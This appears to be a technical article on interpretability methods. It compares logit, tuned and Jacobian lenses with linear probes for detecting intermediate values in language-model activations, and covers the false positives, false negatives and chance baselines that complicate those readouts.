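# How the choice of decoder affects whether an intermediate value counts as present in a model's activations

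## What it means for a value to be present in activations

Given the prompt "(3 + 4) × 5 =", a language model may output 35 without writing any intermediate steps. An interpretability researcher may want to know whether the model computed 7 along the way. The usual test is to record the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes internally, and try to read 7 from them using a function called a decoder. Two decoders can give opposite results on the same activations, because a flexible decoder can add 3 and 4 itself, while a rigid one can miss a 7 that is encoded in an unfamiliar way.

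### Layers, positions and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its prompt into tokens (words, pieces of words, digits, punctuation marks) and replaces each token with a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. These vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step copies information from earlier token positions to later ones, and a feed-forward step, which is a small neural network, processes the vector at each position separately. Each step adds its output to the vector at that position, so the vector is a running sum, called the residual stream.

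An activation, or hidden state, is the vector at one layer and one token position. A model with 12 layers produces 120 activations for a ten-token prompt, so the claim "the model encodes 7" is incomplete without a layer and token position. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that a claim about how a model represents something is well defined only if it specifies the model, the location, the feature and the dataset.

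After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by its output matrix (the unembedding matrix), which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives every token a score that helps determine the next token. A lens is a decoder that applies the same matrix to activations from lower layers, so its output is always in vocabulary tokens. A probe is a separate function that a researcher trains on examples labelled with the value. *Probing artificial neural networks* (2021) defines a probe as a supervised model "subject to constraints on the functional form", and most disputes about probes concern how tight those constraints should be.

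In these models, each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, so its state depends only on the tokens up to that point, as *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) explains. In "(3 + 4) × 5 =", the sum cannot appear before the token 4, and the activation at 4 cannot depend on the 5. Similarly, the worked solution to "The official language of the country whose capital is Vienna is" first identifies Austria and then German, and Austria cannot appear before the token Vienna. A model could also have learned to associate Vienna directly with German, without using Austria, so whether Austria is present has to be checked.

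To check whether an intermediate value is present, researchers run many prompts of one form and measure how well a decoder's guesses match the values in the worked solutions. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (Liang and Pan, 2026) applies this test to a small transformer that works through six internal "latent" positions instead of writing out its steps. The task is to compute s₂ = x₁x₂ + 1 and then s₃ = s₂x₃ + 1, both modulo 50, from three numbers x₁, x₂ and x₃. At the latent positions, before the model gave its answer, a lens assigned the token for the correct s₂ an average probability between 0.36 and 0.71.

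### Recoverable, accessible, used

How strongly that result supports the idea that the model works step by step depends on which of three claims we mean by "the model encodes v". Here, h is an activation and v is the intermediate value.

- v is recoverable from h if some function g, however complex, gives g(h) = v across the prompts under study.
- v is accessible to a stated family of decoders if a member of that family obtains v from h, to a stated accuracy.
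- v is used if the model's later computation depends on v as encoded in h. Altering h so that it encodes a different v should then alter the output in the way the different v requires.

In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) reviewed work across neuroscience, philosophy and computer science and found that the word "representation" refers to much the same three things: information, usable information, and information in actual use. Their second sense also requires that the information matter to the system's goals. An intermediate value meets that condition automatically because it is a step in the worked solution.

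A value can be recoverable in principle but not in practice. Baker and colleagues give the example of an encrypted file, which represents its original contents only for someone with the key and the means to decrypt it. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that, under standard conditions on a transformer's initialization and training, two different prompts produce different final states at the last token with probability one, so the whole prompt is in principle recoverable from that single vector. But their fast algorithm for reconstructing prompts needs the states at every position of a layer, and they left an efficient method that uses only the last vector to future work.

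Whether a value is accessible depends on the family of decoders considered, and researchers disagree about which family should count. *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (Pimentel et al., 2022) lists three rival principles: probes should be linear, because the model's own final layer is linear; they should be as complex as extraction requires; or they should be as simple as possible without losing performance. It adds a fourth, that a probe should have the same form as the model component that would read the value. A probe built like an attention head extracted 28.0 of an estimated 31.2 bits of information about a sentence's syntax tree from BERT, an older language model. But none of BERT's own attention heads produced weights that strongly resembled syntax trees. Several heads together might still use the information, so the paper leaves open whether BERT does.

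In *Represented Is Not Computed*, Darade and Thorat (2026) used a task simple enough that its steps can be written down. They trained ten-layer transformers to report the digit at position D of a number N written in base B. The digit is ⌊N/Bᴰ⌋ mod B, which means dividing N by Bᴰ, rounding down, and taking the remainder after division by B. With N = 255, B = 16 and D = 1, the answer is 15. The transformers got 99.83% of held-out cases right. Darade and Thorat then fitted linear probes to the activations at the token for D. The probes recovered Bᴰ with an R² of 1.00 and the quotient N/Bᴰ with an R² of 0.96, where 1 means perfect prediction.

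A linear probe could read the quotient at a place from which the output positions draw information. To find out what they draw, Darade and Thorat replaced what the output positions received from there with the corresponding material from a second prompt. When the second prompt differed only in N, or only in B, no answers changed. When it differed only in D, 99.84% of answers switched to the second prompt's answer. The quotient depends on all three numbers, so the output positions cannot be receiving it along this route, but they could be receiving D alone. This result covers only one route, but a wider search for the connections the model needs found that N, B and D travel mostly separately and meet late, which makes a hidden quotient elsewhere less likely without ruling it out.

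A model can also use some copies of a value more than others. In Liang and Pan's experiment, s₂ was decodable at all six latent positions. They corrupted x₂ in the prompt and then restored the correct activation at one position at a time. Restoring the first latent position brought back about 80% of the answers, and restoring the second brought back about 70% when done in the earlier layers. Restoring any later latent position brought back none. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points to the same pattern in human vision, where an object's category is decodable from broad parts of the visual system but only some of those signals predict how people categorise it.

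### False positives, false negatives and a two-bit example

A decoder gives a false positive when v is absent from the activation and the decoder computes it from other information there. It can also give a false negative, when v is present in a form the decoder cannot read.

Both errors show up in an example small enough to solve by hand. Let a and b be two bits, each coded as +1 or −1, with all four combinations equally common. The target is their product v = ab, which is −1 exactly when the bits differ (the logical operation exclusive-or). Now compare two activations:

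- State 1 holds (a, b).
- State 2 holds (a, b, v).

A network that produced state 2 has done the multiplication. One that produced state 1 has not.

A small neural network with two hidden units can serve as the decoder. It computes max(0, a + b) + max(0, −a − b) − 1, which equals +1 when the bits agree and −1 when they differ. It scores 100% on both state 1 and state 2, where it ignores the third number, so a researcher who sees only these scores cannot tell the two states apart.

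A linear threshold decodes v less accurately from state 1 than from state 2. On state 1, it computes w₁a + w₂b + t and guesses v = +1 when the result is positive. To be right in all four cases, it would need a positive result for (+1, +1) and (−1, −1), and adding those two conditions gives 2t > 0. It would also need a negative result for (+1, −1) and (−1, +1), and adding those gives 2t < 0. These requirements contradict each other, so the threshold gets at least one case wrong and its accuracy is at most 75%. It reaches 75% by guessing +1 only when both bits are +1. On state 2, it uses the third number and scores 100%.

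A linear decoder can score 75% on the exclusive-or of two features even when the exclusive-or is nowhere in the model's state, so that score is not partial evidence that the value is present. In the LessWrong discussion *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, one commenter tried decoding the exclusive-or of two text features from a language model and got at most 75%, after scoring above 90% on each feature separately. This result gives no reason to think that the model had computed the exclusive-or, though the comment is informal and the commenter had low confidence in it.

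Whether the linear threshold is the right decoder depends on the question. Its 75% accuracy on state 1 correctly indicates that the network has not yet multiplied, even though v can be recovered from that state. Neither decoder shows whether the network uses v, since the layer after state 2 might read only a.

Similar false negatives occur in trained models. Lee and colleagues recount an experiment by Nanda and colleagues on a transformer trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes classifying pieces as black or white reached 62–75% accuracy. When the researchers relabelled the pieces as "mine" or "yours" relative to the player about to move, accuracy rose to 99%. For an occupied square, colour is the product of two bits, whose piece it is and whose turn it is, so the first probes faced something close to state 1. Someone who saw only their results might have concluded that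 the model barely tracked the board. Low accuracy, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes, suggests that the information is absent or that the probe is not expressive enough, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

### Why intermediate values invite false positives

The prompt determines every intermediate value in a worked solution. If the prompt is (3 + 4) × 5, the intermediate sum is 7 whether or not the model computes it. In principle, a decoder could therefore recover the sum from any activation that identifies the prompt, by first recovering the prompt and then doing the addition itself.

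The theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues implies that this is almost always true, and their measurements agree. They compared the last-token states of 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, and found no two identical states in any model or layer they tested. Their algorithm also reconstructed 20-token prompts without error from the states of a single layer of GPT-2 Small. They conclude that when a probe fails, missing information is not the reason. That seems right in principle for functions of the prompt, but some states are very close together. In the first layer of one eight-billion-parameter model, the closest pair was 0.001 apart, and a decoder needs high precision to distinguish such states.

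Being able to recover a value from a model's activations shows almost nothing about how the model solves a problem. The number of vowels in the prompt is also recoverable, even when it is irrelevant to the problem. A model could compute (a + b) × c by adding a and b first, or by computing ac and bc and then adding them. A sufficiently powerful decoder will find a + b, ac and bc in the activations whichever path the model took.

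Restricting the decoder to linear functions makes it harder for the decoder to compute a product itself, but it can still compute a sum. If an activation holds a and b along separate directions, in proportion to their size, a linear probe can read both and add them, even if the model never computes a + b. A similar problem arises with the Vienna question, because a probe trained with countries as labels can learn to match the vector for Vienna to Austria and the vector for Nairobi to Kenya, even if the model doesn't make those connections. Testing the probe on capitals left out of its training rules out this kind of memorization as the explanation for its success.

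*Before the Choice* (2026) concludes that a study of this kind needs reconstruction baselines, which measure how much of the value a decoder could rebuild from input material alone. Darade and Thorat ran two. In the first, linear regression directly on N, B and D reached an R² of only 0.50 for the quotient, against 0.96 from the trained network's activations. In the second, they applied the probes used on the trained network to untrained networks with random weights. Much of the arithmetic was already decodable, in some cases nearly as well as after training. For the quotient, training closed at most about a third of the gap between the untrained network's R² and perfect decoding, which implies an R² of roughly 0.94 before training. An untrained network has not learned to divide, but its random layers mix the inputs in many nonlinear ways, and a linear probe can pick out and weight the useful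 mixtures. The R² of 0.96 is therefore very weak evidence that training taught the model to compute the quotient. The evidence is stronger for Bᴰ, where training closed 98% of the gap at the first layer.

### Four decoders compared

Common decoders differ in how much computation they can perform and in whether they are trained on the correct values of v.

| Decoder | Trained parameters | Sees labels for v? | Error it risks more |
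|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | None; it reuses the model's output matrix | No | False negative |
| Tuned lens | One matrix and one offset vector per layer, fitted to the model's own final predictions | No | False negative |
| Linear probe | A weight vector and an offset for each possible value | Yes | Depends on v: false negative for a product such as ab, false positive for a sum such as a + b |
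| Nonlinear probe | All the weights of a small neural network | Yes | False positive |

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) found both errors in one set of experiments. The study used function vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to push it towards performing a task, such as naming a country's capital. In five of 72 pairings of task and model, steering worked and a two-layer nonlinear probe could read the answer, but the logit lens could not. The same probe had the right colour of an object among its ten best guesses 82–88% of the time in all six models. It did at least as well on every model when trained on shuffled labels, so those scores are not evidence that the activations encode colour.

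In five further pairings, steering worked and the nonlinear probe failed too. These failures may not be false negatives, because a function vector may carry only the task and leave later layers to compute the answer, in which case the answer was not yet there to decode. The same ambiguity arises in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025), which studies image models that count objects. Swapping certain middle-layer activations changed the model's reported count, although probes found little information about the count in them. The swap alone could not show whether those activations carried the count or an earlier signal that the model used to compute it.

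## Logit lens, tuned lens and Jacobian lens

The logit lens, the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens differ in what they do to an activation before they apply the model's output matrix. This difference can affect whether an intermediate value, such as the 7 in a calculation whose answer is 35, appears near the top of the resulting ranking of tokens.

### The logit lens

The researcher who writes as nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020, in the post *interpreting GPT*. Let h_ℓ be the activation entering layer ℓ, and let F_ℓ be the output that this layer adds to it. The vector at the end of the model is then a sum:

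h_final = h_ℓ + F_ℓ + F_(ℓ+1) + … + F_L

Before multiplying this vector by the output matrix W_U, the model rescales it in a normalization step. It then converts the scores to probabilities with a function called softmax. The logit lens does the same to h_ℓ alone, as if the remaining layers added nothing:

logit lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(h_ℓ))

The formula requires no training. The post applied it to the largest GPT-2 model, which has 48 layers, activations of 1,600 numbers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The top guesses in the earliest layers were often nonsense. In later layers they became words of the right kind, and by the middle of the model the eventual prediction usually ranked high.

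This did not have to work. The post points out that a model could perform exactly the same computation as GPT-2 while rotating its vectors at every layer. All the information would survive, but the output matrix would produce gibberish from any layer except the last. Two features of training make this less likely, though still possible. Each layer adds to a running sum, so keeping the same coordinates is easy to learn, and a standard penalty on large weights favours many small changes over a few big ones.

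Even on GPT-2, some readouts are hard to interpret. In one example, the text used the phrase "when people say plasma" and then began to repeat it. The model correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the logit lens ranked the word low at that position until the last few layers. The low rank looks like a false negative, since the model needed the word to copy it, but it may be correct. At the first "plasma", the word stayed unusually high in the ranking through the later layers, so the model may have kept it there and copied it to the second position only in a late layer.

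### Drifting coordinates and the tuned lens

In 2021, nostalgebraist found that the logit lens extracted little from the open GPT-Neo models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) reported that on the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo, the lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21, even in a version that kept the model's last layer. The paper also reported that on BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top prediction in more than half of the layers was often the current input token.

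Part of the problem was that the logit lens on GPT-Neo was biased towards some tokens. Averaged over a large sample of text, its distribution differed from the model's own by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By the same measure, the outputs of a 160-million-parameter and a 12-billion-parameter model from one family differ by only 0.0068 bits. A token can therefore rank high in a logit-lens readout because the lens favours it whatever the input.

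The other part was drift. Belrose and colleagues compared the covariances of activations at different layers and found that they grow less similar as the layers get further apart, often with a sharp change at the last layer. For example, suppose activations have two numbers, and the output matrix scores the token 7 by the first number. A middle layer stores 7 as (0, 1), and a later layer rotates this to (1, 0). The logit lens gives the middle activation a score of 0 for the token 7, although the value is there. Applying the rotation before the output matrix changes the score to 1.

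The tuned lens learns such a correction for each layer. It consists of a matrix A_ℓ and an offset vector b_ℓ:

tuned lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ))

Belrose and colleagues froze the model and trained A_ℓ and b_ℓ to reproduce its final distribution over the next token. They minimized the KL divergence between the lens's distribution and the model's, which is zero when the two match. Training starts from the logit lens, with A_ℓ set to the identity matrix and b_ℓ to zero, and runs for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each. The tuned lens predicted the final output better than the logit lens on every model family they tested, with much less bias. Removing the directions that the tuned lens relied on most also tended to have a disproportionate effect on the model's output.

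### How a lens without labels can compute

The tuned lens is trained to match the model's own output, without labels for intermediate values. Belrose and colleagues give this as an advantage, since training doesn't reward the lens for learning more than the model has learned, as it might with a probe trained on correct answers. But this protection applies to the model as a whole and not to the layer under study, because training does reward the lens for computing at that layer what the model only works out in later ones.

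An affine map (a matrix plus an offset) is enough for some of this work. Take the question about the official language of the country whose capital is Vienna. Suppose that at some layer the last activation holds two separate facts, that the country is Austria and that the question asks for a language, and that the model has not yet combined them. Let the lens give a token one point if it goes with Austria and one point if it is the name of a language:

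- German gets 2 points.
- Vienna gets 1 point, for Austria.
- Swahili gets 1 point, for being a language.
- Nairobi gets 0 points.

The lens ranks German first, although the activation does not yet contain German. It is also unlikely to rank the token Austria highly, because the next word after such a prompt is almost never the country. So the lens gives a false positive for the answer and a false negative for the intermediate value. A linear decoder can find German by adding up each token's scores for two conditions, because only German satisfies both, though it could not compute the exclusive-or of two bits.

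Because of this skip-ahead problem, a missing intermediate value in a tuned-lens readout is weak evidence that the value is absent from the activations, and an early answer is weak evidence that the model has already finished computing it. The tuned lens can still serve its original purpose, which was to follow how the next-token prediction develops.

### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, Anthropic, July 2026) introduces the Jacobian lens. This lens gets its matrix from measurements of how activations affect later vectors, rather than from training to match an output.

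If we change h_ℓ by a small amount δ, the final vector changes by approximately Dδ, where D is a matrix of derivatives called the Jacobian. The entry in row i and column j of D is the change in the i-th number of the final vector per unit of change in the j-th number of h_ℓ. Gurnee and colleagues calculate D from each token position t to that position and every later position t′. They then average over positions and over 1,000 text sequences of 128 tokens:

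J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over prompts, t, and t′ ≥ t

Jacobian lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

If J_ℓ is the identity matrix, this is the logit lens. The Jacobian from one prompt mixes the model's general tendency to output a word with the way the word is used in that prompt. Averaging over many texts should leave mostly the general tendency, so a highly ranked token is one that the activation would make the model more likely to output, now or later, across contexts.

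For a model with activations of 1,600 numbers, the three lenses compare as follows.

| Lens | What replaces the remaining layers | Source of the numbers | Numbers per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Nothing | None needed | 0 |
| Tuned lens | A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ | Training on the model's final output | 1,600² + 1,600 = 2,561,600 |
| Jacobian lens | J_ℓ h_ℓ | Averaged derivatives | 1,600² = 2,560,000 |

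A linear probe with one output for each of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would need about 80 million weights per layer. The tuned lens and the Jacobian lens are much smaller, and they have the same expressivity apart from the offset. They still make different mistakes because the procedures that choose their matrices differ, so expressivity alone is not enough to predict a decoder's mistakes.

The Jacobian lens can also perform part of the model's computation, since a matrix that corrects for a change of coordinates has the same form as one that carries out a step of a calculation. If the later layers turned the direction for 7 into the direction for 35 in most texts, J_ℓ would do so too. Ordinary text rarely involves multiplying 7 by 5, so averaging should largely remove that step, but it is less likely to remove common associations. When Gurnee and colleagues gave a model a list of words, the readout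 after "shark" already included whale, fish and ocean. The ranking alone doesn't show whether the activation held those words or only shark.

### Readouts on prompts with unspoken steps

Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on problems whose intermediate values they already knew. In one prompt, the model had to identify Mars to reach the answer, red. The Jacobian lens's top-ranked word was "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successively later layers. The logit lens also showed Mars and red in the upper layers, but gave fragments such as "vah" below 58% of the model's depth. The tuned lens ranked red first from 38% of the depth onward. In a mental-arithmetic prompt, the model had to evaluate 3² − 2 while copying an unrelated sentence. The Jacobian and logit lenses both showed nine and then seven. The tuned lens showed Mars and nine at some layers of their respective prompts, but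 ranked them below predictions of the output.

They chose these prompts to illustrate the failures, so the examples show that skipping ahead happens but not how often. For a broader test, they assembled six sets of prompts: two-hop facts, associations, multilingual prompts, order of operations in arithmetic, rhymes planned ahead in poetry, and typos. Each intermediate value was a single-token word that did not appear in the prompt or match the predicted output. They counted a value as recovered "at k" if it was among the lens's top k tokens at any layer, at one position they had picked for that prompt. They summarized the recovery rates for different k in a single score, which is 1 if the value always ranks first.

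The Jacobian lens scored highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on two-hop facts and associations, and substantial on the other four. The tuned lens came last on all six and recovered almost nothing on associations and poetry. In those two sets, the token after the chosen position was a full stop or a line break, which is what a lens that predicts the next token should output. This supports the skip-ahead explanation, but the size of the gap also depends on which positions the researchers chose.

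When the same team measured how well each lens predicted the model's actual next token, the order reversed. The tuned lens was the best at every depth, and the Jacobian lens was the worst through most of the network. A lens that predicts the output better can therefore be less useful for finding intermediate values. In the lowest third of the model, the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came almost entirely from the offset b_ℓ, which is the same for every prompt and so carries no information about any particular activation.

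The comparison is limited because Gurnee and colleagues developed one of the lenses, the Jacobian lens, and tested only single-token values, which suit all three. None of the lenses gave meaningful readouts in the lowest third of the model. The researchers don't know whether these layers lack nameable content or hold it in a form that the Jacobian lens fails to read.

### Swapping one intermediate value for another

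A token in a readout could be a by-product that the model never uses. Gurnee and colleagues tested for this by exchanging one value for another in the activations. The Jacobian lens assigns each token a direction, which is that token's row in W_U J_ℓ. At every token position, the researchers measured how much of the spider and ant directions the activation contained, swapped the two amounts, and left the rest of the activation unchanged. They then let the model continue.

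With the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the swap changed the model's top answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-hop factual prompts, with replacements drawn at random from the same category, the answer that fitted the replacement ranked first in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swaps along logit-lens and tuned-lens directions succeeded substantially less often on all three models.

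Gurnee and colleagues found that swaps of the intermediate value, such as spider for ant, took effect a median of about 17% earlier than swaps of the answer, such as 8 for 6. The model was therefore probably using the intermediate value before it had computed the answer. If swapping spider for ant instead changed the answer directly, because the direction for spider contained some of the direction for 8, both kinds of swap should work at the same depth.

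Arithmetic gives a sharper test because the same number should have different effects at different steps. For "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the Jacobian lens on Opus 4.5 ranked 21 highest at about 71% of the model's depth, 42 about eight percentage points later, and 49 only at the end. On Sonnet 4.5, replacing 42 with 63 raised the probability of 70 (63 + 7), while replacing 21 with 63 raised the probability of 133 (63 × 2 + 7). If 63 simply favored one particular answer, both replacements would have raised the probability of that answer. This is strong evidence that the model used 21 and 42 as intermediate values, but it comes from a single expression.

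In another test, where the prompts asked for facts about a country, month, animal or number, swaps changed the answer in 42 of 48 trials with countries but in none of 48 with number words. The model may handle small numbers without using these directions, or may represent them in directions that don't line up with the number tokens, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

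Swaps also show that a value can be readable in several tasks but used in only some of them. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 eight passages in different languages and set four tasks on each. The name of the language appeared in the readouts at similar rates in all four tasks. When they replaced Spanish with French in the activations, the model named French as the language of the passage, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

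In a final experiment on how lenses relate to probes, the researchers built a direction for each intermediate value in 90 two-hop prompts without using the lens. They averaged activations over prompts that imply the value and subtracted the overall average. They then split each direction into a small part, made from up to 25 Jacobian lens directions and explaining roughly 10–15% of the variance, and a remainder. Swapping the small part changed the answer on 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder changed it on 28%, and on only 6% when the researchers also held the small part fixed at its original value. The model therefore mainly used the small part to answer, even though most of what a probe could use to identify the value was in the remainder.

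### What an average Jacobian leaves out

In October 2026, a mathematical analysis examined which directions survive the averaging. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A MATHEMATICAL THEORY OF THE JACOBIAN LENS*, show that the strength with which the average Jacobian responds to a direction v is a product of three factors:

‖J v‖ = a(v) × ρ_τ(v) × ρ_c(v)

Here a(v) is the average size of the effect that a change along v has on later vectors. The other two factors lie between 0 and 1. The factor ρ_τ(v) is high if the effect stays the same across later token positions, and ρ_c(v) is high if it stays the same across contexts. A direction's effect can be large and still average out to almost nothing if it keeps changing sign.

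Because the Jacobian lens averages derivatives over prompts, it can miss an intermediate value that the model uses in every prompt. In the expression (a + b) × c, for example, the derivative of the result with respect to the sum s = a + b is c. If c is +5 in half of the prompts and −5 in the other half, s affects the answer in every prompt, but the average derivative is 0. Real activations have thousands of dimensions, though, and a model may also represent the sum in a way that prepares it to output the number. That effect would survive averaging, so the lens could still detect the sum.

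Ostrow and colleagues also caution that an average Jacobian may not resemble any of the Jacobians being averaged. For each of four open models, they computed 768 Jacobians on text ranging from recipes to Python code and compared how strongly each matrix stretches its main directions. The average differed from the individual matrices on this measure. In a constructed example, every matrix stretches some directions much more than others, but those directions differ from matrix to matrix, so the average stretches all directions equally.

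They tested the theory on two-layer transformers that tracked three hidden variables. When the variables differed only in how long they tended to persist, the Jacobian lens ordered them by persistence, as the theory predicts. When they differed in how fast they changed from token to token, the lens favoured the slow ones, except in one training run at one of the two layers. These results from toy models explain which kinds of value the lens favours, but they don't estimate how often it misses an intermediate value in a large model.

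Gurnee and colleagues also found that combinations of a few lens directions never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in activations. This is consistent with the analysis by Ostrow and colleagues, who prove that the directions an average Jacobian selects can account for almost any share of the variation, because a direction's effect on later vectors is separate from how much the activations vary along it. The low share is therefore not evidence for or against the lens.

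### Values with no single token

All three lenses can output only single tokens from the vocabulary. If a tokenizer splits 4817 into 48 and 17, a lens can at best rank 48 highly at the first step, which wouldn't distinguish 4817 from 4820. Similarly, on a prompt where the unspoken step was photosynthesis, the Jacobian lens showed "phot". Across 126 two-hop prompts, Gurnee and colleagues found that the Jacobian lens ranked the intermediate value in the top ten much less often as the value's length increased from one token to four.

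They tried a workaround called the template lens. For each of about 12,700 words, they had a language model write passages that stop just before the word would appear. They built a direction for the word from the average activation at the end of its passages, relative to the averages for all the other words. This worked about equally well for values of every length tested. But like the tuned lens, the template lens learns to detect the word the model is about to output, and it too sometimes gave the final answer instead of the intermediate value.

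*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, August 2026) proposed another method, the Concept Lens. In the paper's example, a model should infer "black hole" before answering "event horizon", but the Jacobian lens shows only "black", at rank 8. The Concept Lens first takes high-ranking tokens from an existing lens and has the model complete each one into a phrase, given the original prompt. It then derives a direction for each phrase from a separate, fixed prompt and scores how well that direction agrees with the original activation.

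Gong and colleagues tested this on 2,400 prompts and five models of 8 to 70 billion parameters. On average, the right phrase reached the top ten for 36.6% of prompts when the Jacobian lens supplied the tokens, and for 54.5% when the R-lens, a related single-token lens, supplied them. The figure for the template lens was 21.7%. The first stage was the main bottleneck. When they added the right phrase to the candidates by hand, the second stage put it in the top ten for 80.2–98.8% of prompts.

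The decoder might solve the problem itself in the first stage, because its input includes the prompt. Given the right first token, the model completed the phrase correctly in 89.9% of cases. The presence of "black hole" among the candidates is therefore weak evidence about the activation, and the evidence has to come from the second-stage score. The same concern is greater for methods in which a language model describes an activation in free text.

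No word naturally expresses some values. Gurnee and colleagues describe directions in a model that mark the loop variable in a countdown loop, or the first digit of a page range in a citation. The top lens tokens for these directions were unrelated to their apparent meaning.

The Jacobian lens can also miss a value that has a word for it. To continue a text with fixed-width lines, a model has to track the length of the current line. Sonnet 4.5 broke lines at about the right column in eleven test passages, but number tokens were almost entirely absent from the lens readouts. When the researchers asked the model for the line length instead, the numbers appeared. In one passage, swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties then changed the answer from 46 to 65, but the same swap didn't affect where the model broke its lines. The model evidently tracks length in a form that the lens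 doesn't read, and produces a number token only when the task requires one.

### Thresholds and chance levels

A readout ranks the whole vocabulary, so every value has some rank, and researchers have to decide which ranks count as hits. Gurnee and colleagues count only first place in some experiments and the top three or top ten in others. When they compare lenses, they use a score over many cutoffs. Gong and colleagues count a value as a hit if it ranks in the top ten at any layer in a middle band. Others, such as Liang and Pan, report a probability, which is harder to compare across lenses and layers because readouts can differ in how widely they spread probability across tokens.

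Some tokens are more likely than others to rank highly under a lens, depending on the prompt's topic. An arithmetic prompt tends to produce numbers, and a question about countries tends to produce countries. If all 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary were equally likely to rank anywhere, a given token would land in the top ten about 0.02% of the time at a single layer, and about 0.5% of the time in at least one of 25 layers, so almost any result looks impressive against that baseline.

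Suppose the intermediate values are whole numbers from 1 to 50, and at each layer the lens fills its top ten with numbers from that range at random. The right value then has a 20% chance of appearing in any one layer's list. If the lists at 25 layers were independent, it would appear at least once in 99.6% of prompts (1 − 0.8²⁵), even though the lists contain no information about it. Lists at neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the true figure would be lower, but it could still be far above 0.5%. Near misses do fill up readouts in practice. When Sonnet 4.5 silently counted a line of 40 characters, the Jacobian lens showed forty along with 39, 41, 43, fifty and thirty.

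A better chance level comes from scoring wrong intermediate values on the same prompts:

1. Fix the cutoff k, the layers and the token positions before looking at the results.
2. For each prompt, record whether the right value reaches the top k. The average over prompts is the hit rate H.
3. For the same prompt and the same readout, check values that are right for other prompts in the set and wrong for this one. Leave out any that occur in the prompt or equal the final answer.
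4. Average the results for the wrong values to get the chance level C, and report H − C alongside H.

If the right sum reaches the top ten in 62% of prompts and wrong sums do so in 40%, only 22 percentage points of the hit rate depend on the value. Each value is right for some prompts and wrong for others, so a token that the lens favours everywhere raises both H and C. Subtracting C from H therefore largely removes the kind of bias that Belrose and colleagues measured.

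Looser baselines rule out fewer alternative explanations. Gong and colleagues compare their results with a random shuffle of the ranking at each layer, still counting a hit at any layer. This corrects for the number of attempts but not for a lens's bias towards plausible phrases. To test whether a model recognises that it is being evaluated, Gurnee and colleagues subtract the average score of 100 unrelated words, such as "recipe" and "guitar". This corrects for a general shift in the scores, but unrelated words are easy to outscore.

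Wrong values can also be chosen to test a particular rival explanation. For (3 + 4) × 5, adding first gives the intermediate value 7, while multiplying first gives 15 and 20. If 15 and 20 reach the top ten as often as 7 does, the readouts give no reason to favor adding first over multiplying first. Values that appear in the prompt need separate treatment, because Gurnee and colleagues found that just mentioning a concept brought it to first place somewhere in the readouts on most trials.

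Comparing the correct value with wrong ones doesn't reveal whether the lens itself produced it. If the matrix J_ℓ or A_ℓ maps the direction for Vienna to the token Austria, then Austria will rank above Kenya and Hungary on every prompt about Vienna, whether or not the model has computed the country. A second set of prompts can help detect this by keeping the cue but asking a question that doesn't need the value, such as which river flows through Vienna. If Austria ranks just as high on the river question, its rank on the language question may reflect only the association between Vienna and Austria.

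## Linear probes

A linear probe is trained on examples labelled with the intermediate value, so it can find a value that a lens ranks low or that has no token of its own. For prompts such as "2 + 3 * 3 =", *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models* (2025) first looked for the product, 9, among the logit lens's top ten tokens. It then trained linear probes to predict the product from each layer's activations.

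### What a linear probe fits

If the value is a category with K possibilities, the probe has a matrix W with one row per possibility and an offset vector b:

probe(h) = softmax(W h + b)

Training adjusts W and b to raise the probability of the correct label.

If the value is a number, the probe has a single weight vector w and an offset c:

v̂ = w · h + c

Training minimizes the average squared difference between v̂ and v. The usual score is R², which is 1 for perfect prediction, 0 for a probe that always predicts the mean of v, and negative for anything worse.

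A linear probe learns to predict labels that the researcher computed from the worked solutions, whereas the tuned lens learns to match the model's own predictions. Training therefore favors a probe that uses anything in the activation that helps predict v, whether or not the model uses it in that way.

Probes often find a value at an earlier layer than a lens does. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) compared the two on Qwen3-4B, a 36-layer model, as it added three or four numbers. Linear probes identified the current digit of the answer with over 90% accuracy from about layer 24, while the logit lens did so only from layer 30. Both scored below 10% before layer 24, so the activations must have changed around that layer to include either the digit itself or information from which the probe could compute it.

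### Why researchers expect linear codes

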